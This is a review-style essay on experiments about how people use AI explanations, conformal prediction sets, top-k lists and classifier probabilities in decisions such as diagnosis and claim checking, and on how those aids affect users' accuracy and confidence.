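### Changing one's mind

People who do not have to think aloud may barely look at an explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, and others saw the importance of each feature, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. The analysis included 283 people.

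Participants were right 65.5% of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3% after, a significant improvement. But the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), so they would have done about as well by copying it. These figures combine all four versions of the display and therefore do not measure what the explanations added.

Accuracy improved overall, but many changes of mind made answers worse. With two possible answers, every change turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. The reported accuracies and test statistic imply that people changed their answers in roughly 640 of 3,544 decisions, about 440 times for the better and 200 for the worse. How often people switch is therefore a poor measure of whether the advice improved their decisions.

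Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed or ignored it. That figure may exaggerate how little people read, because the case was the easiest of the set and the AI agreed with every participant's first answer.

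Participants spent about 46% less time on their final answer when the AI agreed with them. Compared with no explanation, text explanations made them take about four times as long, bar charts about three times as long, and highlighting almost twice as long. Final answers were right 75.1% of the time when people took less than two seconds, but 66.8% when they took more than 20 seconds. People probably spent longer on difficult cases, so this does not mean that thinking longer made them less accurate.

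People changed their first answer in only 0.68% of cases when the AI agreed with it. Agreement is usually a good reason to keep an answer, but it also makes shared mistakes hard to correct. A doctor who wrongly suspects flu and sees "flu, 60%" has little reason to read an explanation of that prediction. She might reconsider if she notices that the classifier also gives a 37% probability to a cold.

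Bansal and colleagues similarly suggested in 2021 that an AI could present its doubts even when it agrees with the user. This would probably help little if the alternative was wrong too. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the predicted foil was usually wrong when the AI made a mistake.

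## Showing alternatives without contributing features

A display that explains the top two classes, like the one Bansal and colleagues tested, adds both another possible answer and the evidence for it. A display that reads "Flu, 60%. Also possible: cold, 37%; allergy, 3%" contains only names and probabilities. It might remind a doctor of a disease she had not considered or waste her time on one the patient does not have.

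Cohen and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing alternatives without contributing features in a small experiment with visual puzzles. Several larger experiments have instead tested which alternatives to list, and whether to list more of them when the classifier's confidence is low.

### Fixed lists and conformal prediction sets

A top-k list shows the k classes with the highest scores. For the patient with fever, cough and sneezing, a top-2 list contains flu and cold. For a second patient, with scores of 96% for flu, 3% for cold and 1% for allergy, it contains the same two diseases, so the doctor cannot tell from the list alone that the classifier is much more confident in this prediction.

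A conformal prediction set varies in length. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure. With a target error rate of 10%, it would work like this for the disease classifier:

1. Choose a score. The usual one is 1 minus the probability of the class, so a high score means that the disease fits the patient badly. (This conformal score is not the class score.)
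2. Collect calibration data. Take 99 past patients with known diagnoses whom the classifier did not see in training, and compute the score of the disease each one actually had.
3. Set the threshold. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. In general, with n patients and an error rate of α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the 90th score is 0.70.
4. Build the set. For a new patient, include every disease with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 30%.

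Flu scores 0.40, cold 0.63 and allergy 0.97, so the set is flu and cold. In the clearer case, only flu passes the threshold.

The procedure comes with a coverage guarantee:

probability (true class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the score of her true disease is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes her disease. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor classifier produces longer sets.

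The guarantee requires the calibration patients and new patients to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. A clinic that calibrates in winter and uses the sets in pollen season breaks this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all patients. Sets with 90% coverage overall might contain the true disease for 97% of easy patients and only 60% of difficult ones.

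A set also leaves out how likely each class is, so a doctor who sees "flu or cold" cannot tell that flu is more likely. The same 90% appears beside "flu or cold" as beside "flu" alone. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the value of these sets for decisions remains unclear, because coverage guarantees have no simple relation to what decision makers want. The doctor wants the right diagnosis for this patient, and a list that contains the right diagnosis for nine patients in ten only partly meets that need.

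### Alternatives or a signal of uncertainty?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues ran a randomised trial to find out whether people benefit from the changing size of conformal sets or merely from having alternatives. Participants had one of three tasks:

- naming a common object, photographed from an odd angle and shown for 0.22 seconds (20 classes);
- choosing the emotion expressed in a Reddit comment (10 classes);
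- deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as an athlete or a company (20 classes).

The 450 participants formed nine groups of 50. For each of the three tasks, one group worked without help, one saw a top-3 list and one saw a conformal set. The researchers calibrated the conformal sets to match the coverage of the top-3 lists and told participants the coverage. Participants could choose any class, including one outside the list, and saw the correct answer after each question.

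| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's first choice correct | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Correct class in top-3 list | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Correct class in conformal set | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average size of conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Gain in people's accuracy, top-3 list over no help | 0.3 (p = 0.1) | 0.8 (p < 0.001) | 0.6 (p = 0.003) |
| Gain in people's accuracy, conformal set over top-3 list | 0.5 (p = 0.01) | 0.4 (p = 0.02) | 0.7 (p < 0.001) |

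A fixed list of alternatives significantly improved people's accuracy on two of the three tasks, and conformal sets improved it further on all three. On the emotion task, people were right 55.4% of the time with top-3 lists and 59.1% with conformal sets, even though the conformal sets contained the correct emotion slightly less often.

These results do not mean that people need alternatives. Neither display showed probabilities or the classifier's ranking, so people with a top-3 list never learned which class was ranked first. On the emotion task, they would have done better by copying the classifier's top prediction, which was right 67.2% of the time. A conformal set with only one class reveals the top prediction, so part of the advantage of conformal sets may come from revealing it rather than from signalling uncertainty. A group that saw just the top prediction and its probability, such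 as "flu, 60%", would have settled this, but the trial did not include one.

Conformal sets had their largest advantage over the other displays when they contained a single class and so offered no alternatives. A follow-up with 50 new people on the emotion task is consistent with this. When Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient version of the procedure, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 classes and people's accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about equally well with sets of a given size in both versions, but the less efficient version produced fewer single-class sets. The researchers had not originally planned the follow-up, so they present it without significance tests.

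The displays had no consistent effect on speed. On the task with names, people were significantly faster with conformal sets than with top-3 lists or without help, by 0.9 standard deviations in each case. Response times did not differ significantly on the other two tasks, though people without help were fastest on average on the emotion task. A short list saves people from considering every class, but reading it and deciding whether to believe it also takes time.

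On the three tasks, people chose an answer from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. This does not show that they chose answers outside the set when it lacked the correct one. With photographs of bandages, batteries and a few other objects that the classifier often got wrong, people with conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help.

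### Long sets and difficult pictures

The conformal sets in that trial contained about two classes on average, but sets can be much longer when there are 1,000 possible classes. For *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each. A quarter of them saw no prediction, and the others saw the top class with its probability, the top ten classes with their probabilities, or a conformal set. Twelve of the 16 photographs had artificial blur, snow or frost, which made the classifier much less accurate.

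People were less accurate with conformal sets than with top-k displays on ordinary photographs, but more accurate with conformal sets on altered ones. The coverage and length of the sets may explain both results. Among the hardest altered photographs, the conformal set contained the right label for nine in ten, while the top-10 list contained it for only two in ten. But those conformal sets had about 91 labels on average. A list that long can help someone who has no idea what a blurred picture shows, but it burdens someone who can already see that the picture shows a dog.

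The result for ordinary photographs seems to conflict with the trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, in which conformal sets beat top-3 lists on every task. One likely reason is that the top-k displays of Zhang and colleagues included probabilities. These already showed people the classifier's confidence, so they had less to learn from the size of a set. Zhang and colleagues' sets were also far longer.

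Participants could click on a suggested label to browse related ones, so even a wrong alternative could lead them to the right answer. When asked what they would pay to use their display again, they gave similar amounts for all three displays and, if anything, undervalued the conformal sets. They took slightly longer with either kind of list than with a single prediction or no prediction.

### Equal coverage and unequal help

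A designer who aims only for coverage can do harm if short sets help people most. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with another 600 people. Participants judged a person's occupation from a photograph or a biography, or a speaker's emotion from a recording. Some saw ordinary conformal sets, with 90% coverage on average. Others saw sets calibrated separately for each age group or gender, so every group had about 90% coverage.

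Separate calibration made the benefits less equal on all three tasks, although it sounds fairer. Some groups are harder to classify, and the only way to raise coverage for them is to put more classes in their sets. Compared with no help, sets with equal coverage raised participants' odds of a correct answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for photographs of older people, but the decrease was not statistically significant. The unequal benefits closely tracked differences in set size between groups, but not differences in coverage. The researchers therefore recommend giving groups sets of equal size, even though the sets will then be wrong more often for some groups.

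### Must the answer come from the set?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, argue that users should have to choose an answer from the set, because otherwise they must learn when to trust it, as they do with a single prediction. Under this restriction, the system misleads users only when the set omits the right answer, and the designer controls how often that happens.

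In a test of this idea, 2,751 people recruited online labelled pictures from 16 categories. Under the strict rule, people had to choose from the set. Under the lenient rule, they could also select "Other" and then any remaining category. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. The strict rule led to higher accuracy than the lenient one at every level of coverage worth using.

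Suppose a set contains the true disease for 90 of 100 patients. A doctor bound by the strict rule will misdiagnose the other 10. Under the lenient rule, she might diagnose 3 of those 10 correctly but wrongly choose a disease outside the set for 5 of the 90, so the strict rule would give her two more correct diagnoses.

De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, explain the result of the picture experiment similarly. Under the lenient rule, people rarely found the right answer when the set omitted it, and more often missed it when the set contained it. But some of those misses may have been wrong choices within the set, which a strict rule would not prevent.

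The experiment also favoured the strict rule because the classifier was almost nine percentage points more accurate than the participants. Bansal and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier studies of explanations. The participants had no special expertise, although the paper calls them experts. A doctor may have information that the classifier lacks, such as that the patient sneezes only near cats, and a strict rule would stop her from diagnosing an allergy.

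Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) address this objection in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They count a case as harm when someone would have been right alone but is wrong because of the system, as with the three patients above. Their method lets a designer limit how often this happens. Using people's answers from two earlier studies, they found that the settings with less harm also had lower accuracy. Which setting is better depends on whether causing a new mistake is worse than leaving an old one uncorrected, which can't be determined from average accuracy.

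### The best set for a particular user

Conformal sets always include the most probable classes first. De Toni and colleagues show that this order can be wrong for the person who has to choose from the set. In their example, restated here with diseases instead of numbered classes, flu has a probability of 40%, cold 35% and allergy 25%. The doctor choosing from the set never confuses a cold with an allergy, but she sometimes mistakes either for flu, and she cannot recognise flu at all.

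| Set | Correct if flu | Correct if cold | Correct if allergy | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Flu, cold | 50% | 60% | 0% | 41% |
| Flu, cold, allergy | 33% | 60% | 60% | 49% |
| Cold, allergy | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The last set gives the best overall accuracy because it leaves out flu, the option that confuses her. No conformal procedure that ranks diseases by probability can produce this set, because the set omits the most probable disease.

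The example also shows the danger of maximising average accuracy. With the set that maximises it, the doctor would misdiagnose every flu patient, and few clinics would accept a system that omits the most likely disease. Still, the example shows that a useful list depends on the user's mistakes as well as the classifier's probabilities.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently when there are many classes. Their shortcut starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the class that most improves the user's estimated accuracy. The estimate combines the classifier's probabilities with a record of which classes the user tends to confuse. By this estimate, the resulting sets are never worse than conformal ones. The evidence that they work in practice comes from simulated experts, some invented and some built from real people's answers,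 rather than from people who used the sets.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) also uses simulated users, testing prediction sets for plant and animal identification with two artificial decision makers. One recognises the right species whenever it is in the set, so a longer set can only help. The other picks at random from the set, so it has a 10% chance of success with a set of ten species that includes the right one. Real users presumably fall between these extremes, so the best length for a list depends on how well they can tell the candidates apart.

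### Seven possible skin diagnoses

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), reports an experiment in which doctors diagnosed pictures of pigmented skin lesions, choosing from seven possible diagnoses. They worked first without help and then with one of four kinds of support. The 302 participants came from 41 countries, and more than half were board-certified dermatologists.

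When participants saw the classifier's probabilities for all seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. It did not improve when they saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant, or when they saw similar pictures with known diagnoses. Those displays also gave participants a second look at each lesion, so that alone cannot explain the gain. Using the similar pictures took 16.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.6 for the probabilities, and participants increasingly ignored the pictures.

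The large gain may have come mostly from the top class. Each batch of pictures contained equal numbers of the seven diagnoses, and the classifier's average accuracy across the diagnoses was 77.7%, so participants would have done about as well by copying its top diagnosis. The experiment had no group that saw only the top diagnosis. Showing the probability of malignancy is a poor substitute because it does not name a diagnosis. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy in Dermoscopic Melanoma Image Classification* (2020), 12 dermatologists' accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6% with a classifier's help. They had to tell melanomas from moles, so a list of other diagnoses could not have contributed to the improvement.

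How participants changed their minds also suggests that the top class mattered most. When they switched diagnoses, they almost always switched to the classifier's top class. When they kept a diagnosis that differed from the top class, the classifier had usually ranked theirs second or third. Seeing "cold, 37%" might likewise encourage a doctor to keep her diagnosis of a cold, when seeing only "flu, 60%" would have made her give it up. But the picture probably also supports a diagnosis that the classifier ranks second, so participants might have kept it without seeing the ranking.

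The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for the most experienced. Experts gained 13.4 percentage points when they were unsure of their first diagnosis, and nothing when they were confident. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians for skin cancer diagnosis* (2024) found two studies that tested AI support with more than two diagnoses, using pictures taken through a skin microscope. In both, accuracy improved, and the least experienced clinicians benefited most.

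### Misleading probabilities

In a further test with 155 participants, Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the original probabilities and fell by 6.3 points with the altered ones. Participants at every level of experience were vulnerable to being misled.

Seeing all seven probabilities did not protect them, but the test was harsh. If the researchers simply swapped the probabilities of the right diagnosis and a random one, the right diagnosis would usually have dropped far down the list. In many real errors, the right answer is in second place. A list of alternatives might help more in those cases, but this test can't show whether it would.

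### Second opinions

Tschandl and colleagues also tried the probabilities as a second opinion, given after a doctor has made her own decision. Eleven physicians reconsidered cases they had earlier diagnosed face to face, but were not told that the patients had been theirs. For each case, they saw photographs, basic details about the patient and the classifier's probabilities for all seven diagnoses.

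Correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. For benign lesions, the physicians changed 7 of 45 decisions from removing the lesion to monitoring it, without a matching rise in malignant lesions left in place. This would have spared some patients unnecessary surgery.

The comparison has no control group, so some of the improvement might have come from having time to reconsider the case. The researchers also included only lesions that had been removed and examined in a laboratory. These are the cases most likely to include unnecessary operations, and the physicians had no chance to correct the opposite mistake of leaving a cancer untreated.

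## Whether users only become more confident

Some of the physicians in the second-opinion test by Tschandl and colleagues changed their diagnoses after seeing the classifier's probabilities. An explanation might instead only make a doctor more confident in the diagnosis she already had. That can matter too, because she may order a test if she is 75% sure of flu but send the patient home without it if she is 85% sure.

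### Confidence in the decision and trust in the classifier

Suppose the screen shows "flu, 60%" and the doctor diagnoses flu and says she is 80% sure. The 60% is the model confidence and the 80% is her decision confidence. Her trust is her willingness to rely on the classifier, which researchers usually measure by asking people how far they agree with statements about the system. A doctor who has just seen a positive flu test can be very sure of her diagnosis without trusting the classifier at all.

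High decision confidence can make people rely on a classifier less. In the three-step experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in an unaided answer before they saw the AI's. When the two answers conflicted, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. An explanation may therefore raise or lower reliance on the AI, depending on whether it makes people surer of the AI's answer or of their own first answer. Researchers can't tell which happened from a confidence rating taken only at the end.

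### When people are calibrated

People can be calibrated in the same sense as classifiers. If a doctor says she is 70% sure of each of 100 diagnoses, about 70 of them should be right.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients, is right about 70 of them, and says she is 75% sure each time. She is overconfident by 5 percentage points. She then sees explanations, keeps every diagnosis, and says she is 85% sure each time. She is still right about 70 patients, but her calibration is worse because she is now overconfident by 15 points.

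The same increase would have been an improvement if she had started at 55%. The explanations would have raised her confidence to 65%, leaving her underconfident by 5 points instead of 15. Whether a rise in confidence is good therefore depends on where people started.

An explanation could also bring about the most useful kind of change without affecting her accuracy or her average confidence. Suppose she is 90% sure about 50 patients and right about 45 of them, and 50% sure about the other 50 and right about 25. She is still right about 70 patients in total, and her average confidence is still 70%. But this is much more helpful than saying 70% every time, because she knows which patients need another look.

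Most experiments cannot directly measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, because they record confidence on rating scales. A mean of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 does not correspond to any particular percentage. Researchers can tell whether confidence rose or fell, and whether people were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, but not how overconfident people were.

### More confident but no more accurate

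In the three-step experiment, explanations made people more confident but did not make them more accurate. Accuracy was 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer to a visual puzzle and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. For some puzzles, the explanation was a rationale written by a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For others, a different model supplied the answer and the explanation was a heatmap. Participants earned more for correct answers and knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

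Confidence rose significantly (p = 0.01), but accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.96). The effect of the explanation did not depend significantly on whether the AI's answer was right, as one would expect if the explanations made people more confident indiscriminately. But with 27 people, the test could easily have missed a difference.

Cohen and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between confidence and the quality of decisions. The mismatch is clear when the answers before and after the explanation are compared, but not when the unaided answers are the starting point. From the unaided answers to the final ones, accuracy rose by almost 12 percentage points and confidence by only 0.15 points. The AI's answer had made people right much more often but no more confident, so the earlier gain in accuracy may have warranted part of the later rise in confidence.

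Doctors showed a similar pattern in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, 116 clinicians judged whether pictures of skin lesions showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They first worked alone, then saw the classifier's diagnosis. In the third phase, they also saw how certain the classifier was and which features it had detected, such as "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion", outlined on the picture.

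These explanations are unusually close to the classifier's procedure. The classifier first looks for each feature on a list that dermatologists use, then diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. A doctor can therefore check each feature against the picture, which she cannot do with a heatmap that shows only where the classifier found something.

Mean accuracy, with melanomas and moles counted equally, was 66.2% in the first phase, 72.3% in the second and 73.2% in the third. Accuracy was therefore 0.9 percentage points higher with the explanations than with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). Chanda and colleagues report that confidence rose by 12.25% and trust by 17.52% from the second phase to the third, both significant increases.

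Those two percentages make the changes look larger than they were. The mean scores in the paper imply that confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, or roughly 3.5% each. The published figures are probably averages of each picture's percentage change, a method that gives more weight to rises than to falls. If one rating rises from 4 to 8 (+100%) and another falls from 8 to 4 (−50%), the average change is +25%, even though the mean rating is still 6.

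The display of the classifier's certainty probably explains little of the rise in the doctors' confidence, since confidence rose by 0.22 points even for pictures where the classifier was uncertain, compared with 0.28 where it was certain. Familiarity with the pictures is harder to rule out, because the doctors saw the explanations in the last phase, when they rated the same pictures again, and no group repeated the task without explanations.

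The clinicians also agreed with the classifier slightly more often when they saw explanations (79.5% against 77.1%, a statistically significant difference). When the classifier was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but the increase was not significant. The clinicians in both phases were less accurate than the classifier had been on its test pictures (81%), so agreeing with it somewhat more often was not in itself a mistake.

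### When the readers are language models

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, report the same pattern for written accounts of SHAP values. Their title refers to explanations that score well for plausibility and clarity but do not help with any task. However, all 2,730 judgements in their five experiments came from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two language models that stood in for human readers and had also written the accounts.

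The system predicted a household's weekly electricity use. In the first experiment, the language models guessed whether each of 60 predictions was off by less than 5%, by 5% to 15%, by 15% to 30%, or by more than 30%. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Shown to the language models | Correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and input data | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| The same plus SHAP values | 38.3% | 3.41 |
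| The same plus the system's past accuracy | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| The same plus both | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| The same plus both and a written account | 39.2% | 3.92 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. Confidence was significantly higher with the last two displays than with the first three, but the written account did not raise it significantly (p = 0.62). In this experiment, the extra numbers raised confidence more clearly than the prose did. The judges also performed the task badly throughout. Since 29 of the 60 predictions were off by 5% to 15%, anyone who always chose that range would have been right 48.3% of the time.

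Lukassen and colleagues conclude from their five experiments that written accounts inflated confidence without improving accuracy. Based on a control experiment with uninformative text, they attribute this to the presence of text rather than its content. In another experiment, the accounts made the judges worse at noticing that a prediction rested on abnormal input data.

A language model's confidence rating is not evidence of how sure a person would feel, so these results do not show that users become surer of wrong predictions. They are at most a reason to run the same tests on people. Lukassen and colleagues cite related work by Shymanski and colleagues in which human users found uninformative explanations as satisfying as useful ones, but satisfaction is different from confidence.

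### Experiments in which confidence did not change

Other experiments from 2026 found no effect of explanations on decision confidence. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, which is also a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 208 people used an AI to check claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. Each participant judged eight claims. Everyone saw the AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the evidence behind the verdict. The rest of the display depended on the group:

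- 69 people saw an explanation of why the evidence supported the verdict.
- 70 people saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, such as two passages that contradicted each other.
- 69 people saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage.

The groups did not differ significantly in decision confidence, trust or how often they used the AI's verdict. The second kind of explanation did not make people more doubtful, even though it pointed out conflicts in the evidence.

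The evidence boxes may have made the explanations less important. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People with explanations thus read less of the evidence but felt about as sure as people who had read more. The quality of the explanation determines whether reading less saves effort or creates a risk.

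The confidence rating was also unusual in this experiment because participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, rather than saying whether the claim was true. Someone who had no idea whether the claim was true could be completely confident that it needed more research. The researchers also chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

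Warren and colleagues report that people who trusted the AI more followed it more often, with a correlation of 0.43 across all participants. But they also report a negative correlation within each of the three groups. The groups differed little in trust or in their use of the AI, so these figures can hardly all be right.

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested explanations on 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as ward managers or deputies. A program suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. Participants accepted or declined each suggestion, once with a short reason below it ("reduction of overstaffing") and once without.

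Participants' mean confidence was 5.75 out of 7 with the reasons and 5.69 without them. On average, they accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with the reasons and 4.44 without them. Neither difference was significant. With the reasons, participants spent a larger share of the time looking at the suggestions and a smaller share looking at the shift plan, so the reasons changed how they worked even though their confidence stayed about the same.

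With only 16 people, the study would probably have detected only a large effect. The explanations were also very brief and described suggestions from a set of rules rather than a classifier's predictions. The experienced planners may have been able to see for themselves that a shift had too many nurses, in which case they learned nothing new from the explanation.

### Persuasive explanations

If explanations work mainly by persuasion, more persuasive ones should have larger effects. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half predicted whether a student would pass a course, and half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. One group saw nothing else. The other three also saw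 a written explanation, which was neutral for one group, somewhat persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third.

Participants followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase with somewhat persuasive explanations was only marginally significant, and extremely persuasive ones produced no significant increase. Marusich and colleagues suggest that people may not have found the exaggerated language convincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong, as with the single-class explanations that Bansal and colleagues tested in 2021.

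Marusich and colleagues found that participants were right more often when they felt more confident, and that this relation was about the same whichever explanation they saw. The researchers had expected persuasive explanations to weaken it.

That result leaves open whether the explanations made people overconfident. When the doctor goes from 75% to 85% for every patient, the relation between her confidence and her accuracy stays the same, because she has raised her confidence equally for right and wrong diagnoses. The experiment does show that people can follow an AI more without any sign that they have become worse at knowing which of their own answers to doubt.

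### Displays that lowered confidence

In the study *Won't you see my neighbor?*, people became less confident when they saw additional pictures. The 149 participants predicted whether an image classifier would label a picture as related to baseball. One group saw only that picture. In the last two of three rounds, the other group also saw the four pictures that the classifier treated as most similar to it.

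The similar pictures slightly lowered participants' confidence but improved their predictions. In the final round of 20 pictures, participants who saw them made 14.3 correct predictions on average, compared with 12.8 for those who didn't. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20, so assuming it was always right would have worked nearly as well as seeing the similar pictures, and better than the predictions of participants who didn't see them.

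The researchers had chosen pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class. A picture of a baseball player surrounded by pictures of footballers gives people a reason to think the classifier might get it wrong, which may be why they felt less sure. But the difference in confidence is small. The significance test also treated 5,960 ratings from 149 people as if they were independent, so a few people who habitually choose low numbers could have produced some of the difference.

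The ratings also concerned the classifier's output, so they are not decision confidence in the strict sense. The participants did decide for themselves what each picture really showed, and the similar pictures made them less accurate. Before seeing any, the group correctly identified 98.9% of the pictures. In the two rounds with similar pictures, it correctly identified 92.4% and 93.4%, while the comparison group stayed at about 98%. A doctor who sees that most similar patients had a cold may likewise learn something about the classifier and begin to doubt a correct diagnosis of flu.

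Rollwagen and colleagues also found that confidence fell in another part of their experiment with hospital staff, in which participants read forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. With a plain forecast, their mean confidence was 5.00 out of 7. It fell significantly, to 3.94, when a shaded band showed the probable range of the true value. When participants could also see how well earlier forecasts had done, it was 4.44, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures.

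Many of the participants did not understand the band, which casts doubt on whether it made them appropriately cautious. When they had to name the days on which the forecast of care needs was most certain, on average only 41% of the days they named were correct, compared with 96% when they had to name the days that needed a change of plan. Their confidence was not significantly related to their performance on the questions common to all three displays.

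Participants may have felt less sure because they had just struggled with two difficult questions about uncertainty, rather than because they saw the band. They answered these questions only when the display contained the band, and they rated their confidence afterwards. The experiment therefore does not show that a shift planner who saw the band at work would lose confidence.

### Features that conflict with what users believe

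A list of contributing features can also make people more confident in some decisions and less confident in others. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of explanations at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there judged whether newly registered people were likely to remain unemployed for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, they received predictions from a model made of decision trees. They could keep or change its assessment of low, medium or high risk, and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5.

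The researchers randomly assigned three job centres (79 counsellors) to show explanations and three others (77 counsellors) to show none. All counsellors saw the risk level and a score, and those with explanations also saw six features chosen by their SHAP values. For a high-risk prediction, these were the six that raised the risk most, so the display contained no evidence against the prediction.

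College education was the main point of conflict. The model tended to rate college-educated people as more likely to stay unemployed, whereas counsellors in the comparison group tended to lower its ratings for them. Wan and colleagues inferred that counsellors believed the opposite of what the model had learned. The inference is plausible, but it is based on the counsellors' behaviour, and a group average may not describe any particular counsellor.

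The researchers then analysed 5,728 high-risk predictions. When college education was not among the six features, counsellors with explanations were right 3.5 percentage points less often than those without. When it was, the gap was 10.4 points wider. For counsellors without explanations, the researchers sorted cases by the features that the display would have shown.

The change in confidence depended on what the counsellor did. The table shows how the effect of the explanations differed when college education was among the features:

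| | Counsellor kept the high-risk rating | Counsellor changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct assessments | −4.9 points (not significant) | −21.5 points |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | +0.17 | −0.16 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that the displayed feature drew attention to the disagreement and away from other relevant facts. Counsellors who deferred to the model felt more confident, while those who overruled it felt less so. This does not fit the idea that explanations simply make people overconfident, since confidence fell in exactly the cases where accuracy fell most. Counsellors overruled the model in these cases despite having some sense that their decisions were doubtful.

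The split by the counsellors' actions should be interpreted cautiously, because the explanations may have affected which ratings they changed. If counsellors with explanations overruled the model in more doubtful cases, average confidence in those cases would be lower even if no counsellor had become less sure of the same case. There were also only six job centres, and differences between their local labour markets could account for some of the effect. Comparing people with and without college education at the same centres reduces this problem but does not remove it.

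The timing may also have mattered, because the experiment's final months fell in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when past experience was an unusually poor guide to who would find work. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that in other circumstances the counsellors' belief might reflect useful information that the model lacks. In that case, drawing attention to the conflict could improve decisions.

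### Does more confidence without more accuracy mean persuasion?

Most of these experiments do not provide enough evidence to conclude that the explanation only persuaded people, even when confidence rose and measured accuracy did not.

Confidence is easier to measure precisely than accuracy, because a diagnosis is either right or wrong, while a confidence rating can register a slight change. If a doctor is right about 70 of 100 patients, the margin of error on her accuracy is about 9 percentage points either way. If her confidence ratings typically vary by 15 points around their average, the margin of error on that average is about 3 points. An experiment could therefore detect a 5-point rise in confidence but miss an equally large rise in accuracy.

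This may have happened with the dermatologists. In a later study of the same type of system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 pictures. They were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with an ordinary AI, a significant difference. The 0.9-point difference that Chanda and colleagues measured is compatible with a small but real benefit. If the benefit exists, at least some of the additional confidence was justified.

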